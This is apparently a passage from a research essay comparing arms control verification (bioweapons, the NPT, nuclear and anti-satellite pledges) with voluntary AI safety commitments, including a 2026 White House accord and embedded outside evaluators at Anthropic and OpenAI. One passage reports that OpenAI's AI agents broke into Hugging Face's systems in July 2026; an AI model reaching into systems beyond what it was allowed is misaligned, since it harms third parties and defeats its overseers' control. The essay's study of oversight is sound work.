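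The Iraqi case also shows that auditors can sometimes catch a biological programme through its supplies, much as they would a nuclear one. UNSCOM asked Iraq's suppliers for their records and learned that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted producing biological agents in July 1995, a month before a senior defector left the country. In the Soviet Union, regular inspections would also have made it harder to hide tens of thousands of workers, and each visit would have given another insider like Pasechnik a chance to speak.

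However, the 1991 visitors knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Routine inspectors in the 1980s would have had a list of declared sites written by the Soviet government. A cover story can also last for years at a site that inspectors visit. UN inspectors first went to Al Hakam in 1991, and Iraq maintained for nearly four years that the plant made animal feed.

Biology also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. If a bacterium divides every half hour, twenty divisions turn one gram into a tonne in ten hours, given enough nutrient and a large enough vessel. Real production takes days, but a government could still destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a vial.

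The Soviet Union would probably have refused a convention with serious inspections in 1972, as it had refused such inspections for nuclear testing, so the choice then was between a ban without inspectors and no ban.

The arguments for inspection are most convincing for a programme as large as the Soviet one, which needed factories, test ranges and a town-sized workforce, and much weaker for one that fits in a single laboratory. Inspections might have pushed the Soviet Union towards a smaller programme, which would still have reduced the threat of biological attack across a continent.

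Mutual visits might also have weakened the motive to cheat. Alibek said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them derelict or converted.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Teams went to civilian facilities in all three countries, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years over access to military laboratories, and Russia never opened its military biological institutes to the teams.

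Meanwhile, from 1995, members of the convention negotiated a verification protocol that included declarations, routine visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. A draft was ready by the spring of 2001. That July the Bush administration rejected both the text and the approach. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater, and that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that visits could make cheating riskier even if they were not certain to detect it.

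Both objections have some force. The protocol's routine visits would have gone to the places where a careful violator was least likely to work. But the American position also protected activities that other governments might have questioned. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret US projects, one of which built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Washington considered the work defensive and therefore legal. An inspector would have needed to judge the project's purpose, because the bomblet would have looked like a weapon.

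The negotiations did not recover, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The National Institute for Public Policy considers violations inevitable but thinks the ban may be worth having for the norm it sets. Since 2021 the United States has stated in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies this, and no international inspector has the authority to visit its laboratories and check.

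## Comparisons across many treaties

Many arms control agreements, like the Biological Weapons Convention, have no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. The largest category, nearly 40 per cent, had none. The rest let members raise concerns, required them to report on their own behaviour, or gave an independent body the right to check.

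The data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University contain 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. Monitoring technology became cheaper throughout those decades, so lower cost is not enough to produce such agreements. Tefera and colleagues think rivals accept verification when both feel vulnerable and have some trust in each other.

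The categories are rough. SALT I had no inspectors, and under the INF and START treaties the two governments inspected each other, but Tefera and colleagues name SALT, INF and START as products of a golden era of independent inspection. An agreement with no oversight clause may also be easy to monitor from outside, as the 1963 test ban was.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) used the same centre's data to score 31 agreements for verification intensity on a scale from 0 to 100. An agreement scores higher if it has more monitoring mechanisms, gives inspectors deeper access, makes inspections automatic and covers more phases of a weapon's life. Independent inspectors and provisions on national technical means count for less. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 14 points higher than agreements on low-risk ones.

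Both analyses come from a two-day research exercise in April 2026, and both measure how states designed agreements, not whether they complied. The table therefore lists the scores of seven agreements next to their compliance records.

| Agreement | Score | Compliance record |
|---|---|---|
| START | 58.7 | No major violation established |
| New START | 56.8 | Russia stayed within or close to the limits, even without inspectors |
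| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Russia violated it after inspections ended, according to the United States |
| Iran deal of 2015 | 48.8 | Iran complied until a year after the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | No known major violation |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | No known major violation |

Serious violations occurred under treaties near both ends of the scale. The two treaties with the lowest scores forbid things few governments wanted to do, namely putting military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. The Antarctic score looks too low, because the treaty lets its main members send observers anywhere on the continent at any time.

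### Suspicion comes first

Governments do not choose the level of monitoring at random. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. She asks why some rivals agree to light monitoring, such as exchanging reports, and others to intensive monitoring, such as inspections.

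She attributes this to uncertainty about the other side, especially after upheaval in its domestic politics. Governments that expect each other to cooperate can often manage with an informal understanding. If unrest or a change of leadership in one country makes the other government less sure, that government may hedge by putting the understanding in writing and adding light monitoring. Governments that expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing. If one begins to think its rival may have changed, it may risk a deal, but only with intensive monitoring.

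Uncertainty in this sense is greatest when a government thinks its rival is equally likely to have a strong or a weak incentive to cheat. Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible, though most people would expect doubt to prevent one.

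If she is right, governments tend to use intensive monitoring where they already fear cheating. As with Versailles and the naval treaties, a simple comparison could then make inspections look harmful even if they prevented much cheating.

A list of signed agreements also leaves out proposals that failed. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, tried to cover every arms control agreement that states had proposed since 1945, including those they never signed. Fear of cheating gives a government a reason to want strict legal terms, but the same terms might later restrict its own actions. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, coded nearly 200 treaties of all kinds by how they supply information about members' behaviour. These data sets help explain why treaties are designed as they are, but studying compliance also requires evidence of what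 members did afterwards.

### Agreements that last and agreements that work

*Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* is one of the few comparisons that judge outcomes. It covers 22 agreements on non-nuclear forces since the First World War and looks for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. Failure was more likely when rival great powers limited the size of each other's forces. It was also more likely when they did not delegate any of the implementation to an outside body.

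The second result offers some support for neutral inspectorates. But the analysis sorts agreements by four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, and many of these combinations may include only one or two agreements. Agreements can also fail for reasons other than cheating. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. It collapsed after the Warsaw Pact dissolved and several of its members joined NATO, and closer monitoring could not have solved that problem.

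*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists 29 European agreements, only ten of which were still in force. The oldest four of those ten predate the Second World War and restrict military activity in particular places: Svalbard, the Åland Islands, the Aegean islands and the Turkish Straits. The naval treaties that limited the number of ships all ended. Restrictions on a small area are often easy to check, but they also constrain a great power less than limits on its whole fleet.

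Lippert also found that European states concluded 29 of their 37 agreements in the optimistic years after the two world wars and around the end of the Cold War, which make up only about a third of the period. Sensor technology hardly explains this pattern, since it kept improving when optimism faded.

Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, tested whether verification and other design features help agreements last. How long an agreement lasts is easy to determine but is a poor measure of compliance. The INF Treaty remained in force for about a decade after missile tests that the United States considers violations, while New START expired on schedule with both arsenals close to its limits.

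### Would they have done it anyway?

Downs and colleagues warned that treaty members may be doing only what they would have done anyway. Political scientists say that such a treaty screens its members instead of constraining them. In 2005, the political scientist Jana von Stein tested this possibility on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments. Once she accounted for states' reasons for accepting the rule, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own.

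In *On compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argued that governments generally mean to keep their promises, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that change takes. If so, the best response to a breach is usually to clarify the rule or help the government meet it. Downs and colleagues replied that deeper agreements need enforcement. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, they found that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

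Some breaches of the NPT have been deliberate and others have not. Members must bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months of joining. According to Kaplow's 2013 working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, only 55 per cent of members had one in 1995. By 2010, 87 per cent did. Most of the late governments had no bomb programme to hide, so reminders and technical help were a sensible response. Iraq's secret enrichment plant, which used calutrons, was a deliberate breach.

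When a government is honest, cheaper monitoring reveals misunderstandings while they are easy to correct. It can also reveal violations by a dishonest government, but Iklé's question of how to respond to them remains.

### An estimate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have done more to separate screening from constraining for the NPT than for any other arms control treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarised 13 statistical studies in 2016. Six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

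They then tried to deal with the selection problem directly, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2021 review from the think tank CSIS. They used each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in a given year. They then matched members with otherwise very similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

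Matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and a government may stay out of the treaty because it secretly wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor like this would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though a smaller one could still shrink it considerably. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, and there are so few programmes that a handful of changes to the data can matter. The estimate makes it likely that the treaty restrained some governments, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

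The estimate also measures the effect of membership as a whole, which includes accepting inspections, getting help with nuclear energy and risking sanctions for cheating. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two main reasons why the treaty might work. Cheating has worse consequences when other states have better information, and domestic politics favours compliance. Comparing members with non-members cannot separate these two effects.

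### When a violation becomes known

By exposing violations, cheap monitoring may encourage more of them. Kaplow tested this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In his theory, each government complies as long as it believes that enough others do. How many is enough varies by government, and one with no interest in the bomb may not care whether others comply.

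Kaplow measured the treaty's record as the number of members with weapons programmes each year minus the number three years earlier. When this figure was higher by one, the odds that a given member was pursuing nuclear weapons were about twice as high. For most members, the odds were so close to zero that doubling them hardly mattered. For a country that resembled past violators, the probability of a weapons programme was about 25 percentage points higher when the treaty's record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving.

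The treaty's record had no significant effect on other members when fewer than a quarter of members had full inspections, but above that level the effect could be large. Kaplow's explanation is that a lack of reported violations reassures governments only if inspectors would probably have found any. Better monitoring therefore makes a good record more reassuring and a bad one more damaging.

Members were also less likely to seek weapons when a larger share of them had full inspections. This evidence is weaker because that share is a single figure for each year and mostly rose over time, so statistical analysis cannot separate its effect from that of the end of the Cold War.

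Another problem with the treaty's record is that, as Kaplow describes the count, it includes the country whose decision it is supposed to explain, so a government that starts a programme makes the record look worse just as it begins to cheat. The link remained in another test that counted only violators in other regions, which avoids this problem. The count also includes programmes that other governments did not yet know about, such as Iraq's for much of the 1980s. When Kaplow assumed that some governments learned of programmes five years late, the result was similar. The link therefore looks real, though its size is doubtful. In a later book chapter, *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) still treats a treaty's recent record as a key influence on whether its members comply.

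### Reasons to keep a violation quiet

Exposing a violation can weaken a treaty. Neighbours may feel threatened and arm themselves, and distant governments may conclude that violations are more common, and less shameful, than they had thought. A government that wants to protect the treaty therefore has good reason to expose a violation if it can get the violation reversed, or if other countries are unlikely to copy it. Otherwise, keeping quiet may protect the treaty better.

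American officials have reasoned similarly. Declassified documents show that in 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought the United States could not make Israel give up its nuclear programme. That summer he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or their own bombs, and that other countries would decide against joining the NPT. President Nixon probably promised the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would not press Israel to disarm if it neither tested nor announced its weapons.

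The United States also kept quiet about the programmes of India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It disclosed South Korea's programme in the 1970s because it was confident of stopping the work. It did not expect to stop Brazil's programme but disclosed it anyway, since Argentina was the only likely imitator and did not seem alarmed. Disclosure sometimes meant telling other governments in private. Friendship does not explain these choices well, because South Korea and Taiwan were close American partners and Washington disclosed the programmes of both.

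Secrecy has a price as well. Governments that suspect Washington of hiding some violations will take less comfort from its silence about the rest.

### When anyone can publish the picture

Cheap satellite images give governments less control over whether a violation becomes public. A university laboratory or a newspaper can buy a photograph and publish it even if nobody has a plan to reverse the violation it shows. If Kaplow is right, this should make a clean record more convincing and a bad one more likely to lead other states to violate, at least for weapons that are visible from above.

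Governments would also have more trouble settling small matters discreetly. Washington and Moscow would probably have found it more awkward to reclassify Russia's 2007 test missile if private analysts had already announced a violation. Analysts will sometimes be wrong, and they have no duty to hear the accused government's explanation before they publish.

A government accused on the basis of a photograph can still deny the facts, or it can argue that the rule does not apply to the case or is unfair. At Krasnoyarsk, the dispute was about the radar's purpose.

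Official confirmation may matter more than public knowledge. *The New York Times* reported on Israel's arsenal in 1970. American officials had expected such leaks but hoped that enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back for "at least five to ten years". A government can also stay silent about a commercial image, though its own parliament and allies will find the silence harder to accept. Nobody has compared what happened after private groups exposed violations with what happened after governments did, so the net effect is a matter of judgement. It probably depends on whether the violator can still be persuaded to stop.

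### The American compliance reports as data

The longest-running list of arms control violations comes from the US government, which has published compliance reports since 1984. Ford reviewed the editions up to 2020 while he was a senior State Department official. The first editions covered only the Soviet Union. In the 1990s officials began to assess many more countries and treaties, partly because of a 1994 law, so the number of violations listed per year would have risen even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

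The reports have also missed violations. The 2010 to 2013 editions stated that no new issues had arisen under the INF Treaty, but later editions dated Russia's secret missile programme to the mid-2000s. A researcher who relied on the earlier editions would have recorded four years of compliance during what Washington now calls a violation. In the 1980s, the reports wrongly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

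Changes in wording are hard to interpret too. In the 2003 and 2005 editions, officials found Russia in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention because its declarations were incomplete. In 2010 officials wrote only that they were "unable to ascertain" whether the declarations were complete. They may have had new evidence or become more cautious while relations were better.

Ford concludes that Moscow complies better when its relations with Washington are good. That is plausible, but Washington is probably also slower to accuse Moscow at such times, so the reports alone cannot show whether Russian compliance improved.

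In *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 edition for accusing Russia of tiny nuclear tests without publishing evidence and for leaving the details to a classified annex. The federation thought the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties.

The criticism of the evidence is fair, and outsiders cannot check a finding whose basis is secret. But the federation agreed that Russia had probably violated the INF Treaty. The same edition also found Russia in compliance with New START, which the administration was reluctant to extend, so officials did not just write whatever suited the policy. The reports are a good record of what Washington was willing to allege in a given year, but their count of violations needs checking against other sources.

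### The missing study of cost

None of these studies isolates the effect of monitoring cost. Vaynman comes closest to discussing it, since she treats both the expense of monitoring and the secrets it reveals as reasons to prefer light monitoring. But she studies political upheaval, not cheaper sensors. Kaplow measures how many members accept inspections, which depends on much more than cost.

A cheaper sensor usually becomes available to everyone at about the same time, while many other things are changing, so its effect on compliance is hard to isolate. A convincing study would need monitoring to become cheaper for some limits and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how much the parties distrusted each other. Satellites came close to creating these conditions in the 1960s because they could count silos but not stored warheads. But Washington and Moscow then limited only what satellites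 could count, so there is no compliance record for stored warheads to compare with the one for silos.

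## Voluntary pledges by governments and companies

Washington and Moscow once made voluntary pledges to cut warheads that satellites could not count. The pledges were not legally binding, and no inspectors checked them. Governments and AI companies have since made many more voluntary pledges. Outsiders can check some of these at almost no cost and others hardly at all, which allows a rough test of whether governments and companies are better at keeping the pledges that are easy to check.

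### Short-range weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev a month earlier, and US officials worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet warheads in several republics. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, extended these promises.

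A treaty would have taken years. Nuclear artillery shells are small, and the guns that fire them also fire conventional shells, so satellites could not count the nuclear shells by counting launchers. Inspectors would have had to enter warhead stores, which were among the most secret places either military had.

The pledges also lacked a baseline. Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based short-range warheads and half of those for air defence missiles. Russia has never published how many it had, so outsiders cannot check whether it made these cuts.

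Most outside experts believe that both countries made deep cuts. The Soviet stock was probably well over 10,000 in 1991, and recent American estimates for Russia are between 1,000 and 2,000. However, in 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises. Russian officials replied that year that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures and not obligations. Later American compliance reports repeated the charge, mainly because Russia still has nuclear warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles.

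The pledges seem to have worked best for weapons that neither army wanted any more. The United States had little use for nuclear shells in Germany once Soviet troops were leaving. But Russia came to value short-range nuclear weapons more as its conventional forces weakened, and American doubts about the weapons it kept grew. Both governments have begun to reverse parts of the policy, which they could do without leaving a treaty. In 2023 Russia said it was moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, and the US Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

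### A pledge whose breach leaves wreckage

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Five months later the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and nearly forty countries have made the same promise.

Checking a pledge not to destroy satellites costs almost nothing extra, because military and commercial radars already track debris larger than about ten centimetres to prevent collisions. Much of the tracking data is public. Radar operators would soon notice if a satellite broke into a thousand fragments.

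In the first three years of the pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, nobody caught a participating country breaking it. That is a much better record than the one for short-range warheads, but this pledge demanded less. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown they can destroy a satellite with a missile. Of the four, only the United States made the pledge, and it had already destroyed one of its own satellites in 2008. Russia and China voted against a December 2022 United Nations resolution calling for the same restraint, and India abstained. None of the three conducted a destructive test in those years either, so the pledge may not be what restrained the participants. Debris from a test endangers the testing country's own satellites, which is a reason for restraint even without a pledge.

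The pledge also doesn't cover actions that produce no wreckage. A government can still fire the same missile and miss on purpose, jam a satellite's signals, or steer one spacecraft close to another. As with missile silos, governments limited the activities they could observe and remain free to compete in other areas.

### Human decisions that nobody outside can see

After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armies use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement both as humans taking part in any military decision that an AI system makes and as no major military operation beginning without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but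 not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Satellites don't help here, because a strike planned by software looks the same from orbit as one planned by an officer. Even an inspector inside a command post might watch an officer approve fifty targets in a minute without learning whether the officer had considered any of them, yet the inspector would learn a great deal about how the host fights. This severe transparency-security trade-off makes serious checks unlikely.

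The understanding could hold anyway, because commanders have their own reasons not to hand over control to software. Those reasons would weaken if software began to win battles by acting faster than people can. Neither government could then tell whether the other had stopped waiting for human approval. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for the lead in AI.

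### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

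In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

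The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The table gives the averages by commitment. The last column is a rough judgement of how easy each promise is to check, which Wang and colleagues did not rate.

| Commitment | Average score | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Most of it, by testing the product |
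| Public reporting | 64% | Whether the report exists and what is in it |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Published work |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Membership of a forum, but not what members share |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 35% | Only what the company publishes |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Announced projects |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Whether a scheme exists |
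| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Very little |

The two figures for weight security differ because of one company, Palantir. Wang and colleagues list it in their text among the companies with no points but give it full marks in their chart.

Companies appear in the table to keep visible promises better, partly because of how the scores were assigned. A company that published nothing received a zero, even if it guarded its weights well. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences, since a description could help a thief. The top score is also inflated, because half of the companies made no sound or image models and most of those received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

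It is fairer to compare promises that are equally easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Every company had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government nonpublic information. The low score for reward schemes, on which eight companies scored zero, probably reflects real inaction as well, because a company has to advertise a reward for it to work. Companies apparently kept visible promises more often when doing so also served their business.

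The commitments may also have changed little. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. They had no scores from before 2023 for comparison, so the companies may have promised only what they would have done anyway, a possibility Downs and colleagues raised about members of treaties.

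### Safety documents that came late

A missing document is among the easiest breaches to detect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they would not accept and how they would test for them. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025, and several missed it. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not produce it until August.

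Companies also usually publish a "model card" or "system card" that describes a new model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

Outsiders noticed all of this within days. Google replied that its release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The 2023 commitments also left room for this sort of defence, because in their original form they applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market. A company could release a slightly weaker model without breaking its word.

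Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI, and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. No government penalised any of the three companies. Five days after the release of Grok 4, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Publicity may have led the companies to publish the missing documents sooner, and some governments have since required safety reporting by law. Detection was close to certain in these cases, but it did not ensure that companies met their deadlines.

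### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page text describes "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other computer systems.
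2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summed up the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

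A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment criticized the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official objected that the accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. The criticism is slightly unfair, since the signatories also say their companies are "committed to doing this". But the commitment has no deadline, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could hire an evaluator, ask it one narrow question and claim to have complied.

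The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The countries that signed were France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US treasury secretary attended the meeting.

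The Paris Call contains more specific promises. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their most advanced models, to build ways of shutting them down, and to give qualified independent experts the means to evaluate them. The signatories agreed to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format and to collect them in one public repository. If the repository is built, it will make checking much easier, because a missing entry will be obvious. However, the signatories promised only to study a possible mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed.

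### Evaluators inside the companies

The third layer of the accord, outside evaluation, already had some history. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With so much material to read, they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Software can make it cheap to read a company's records, but in this case the cheap reading was not very reliable. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones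 has sued OpenAI.)

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. As with Bush and Gorbachev, one rival matched the other without a formal agreement. Both companies made their promises before signing the accord, although they later cited it when they announced their evaluators. Similar arrangements at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

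On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR the promised access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, with the exceptions listed in the table. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

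On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their respective agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
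| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models and records; OpenAI can withhold information for security or to protect trade secrets | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
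| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Public reports after OpenAI removes confidential information | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can object in public without revealing the withheld information | Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work | Transluce can say publicly whether the limits affected its conclusions |

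Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It may not publish results about internal models, where an embedded evaluator could contribute most because outsiders can already test models on the market. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

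OpenAI's other two agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, but with a smaller scope than METR had proposed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an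 awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has plausibly kept its commitment under the accord but has not met Altman's pledge. Both judgements look right. Altman's pledge was specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company fell short, while the accord was loose enough for a pilot project to satisfy it. Easy checking therefore gives a company that expects close scrutiny a reason to promise less or use vaguer words.

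Evaluators also face a commercial version of the secrecy problem that keeps inspectors out of military bases. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The information a company most wants to protect can be the information that shows how dangerous a model is. METR's access excludes model architecture, much as a state might cover a sensitive machine before inspectors arrive. CNA also describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

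In early December 2026, these arrangements were still too new to show whether having evaluators on site changes what a company does, and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun.

### How the conditions differ from a treaty's

Under New START each government was both inspector and host, so it could withhold its own cooperation if the other side obstructed inspections. AI companies do not inspect one another, so a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a rival and cannot check whether that rival is being equally careful. The signatories of the White House accord, who include no Chinese developers, declared each company responsible for its own technology, and no company's promise depends on what the others do.

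Voluntary pledges are also easier to leave than treaties. The United States had to give six months' notice before it could leave the INF Treaty, which gave other governments time to react. Neither the short-range nuclear pledges nor the accord had a notice period. When a company stops keeping a promise, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has abandoned the promise, reinterpreted it or fallen behind schedule.

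In a treaty dispute, the accuser is usually a rival government with its own satellites and a strong interest in finding violations. AI companies choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI can reject individual members of an evaluator's team. An evaluator that hopes for wider access next year may hesitate to publish a critical report, although METR's right to object publicly to redactions at Anthropic reduces that risk. Journalists, former employees and rival researchers are more independent but have much less access.

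The penalty for a breach matters most. In the simple inspection game, a 25 per cent chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating because the penalty was 60. With a penalty of 5, the chance would have to reach 80 per cent. The missing safety documents suggest that the penalty for a late report was close to zero.

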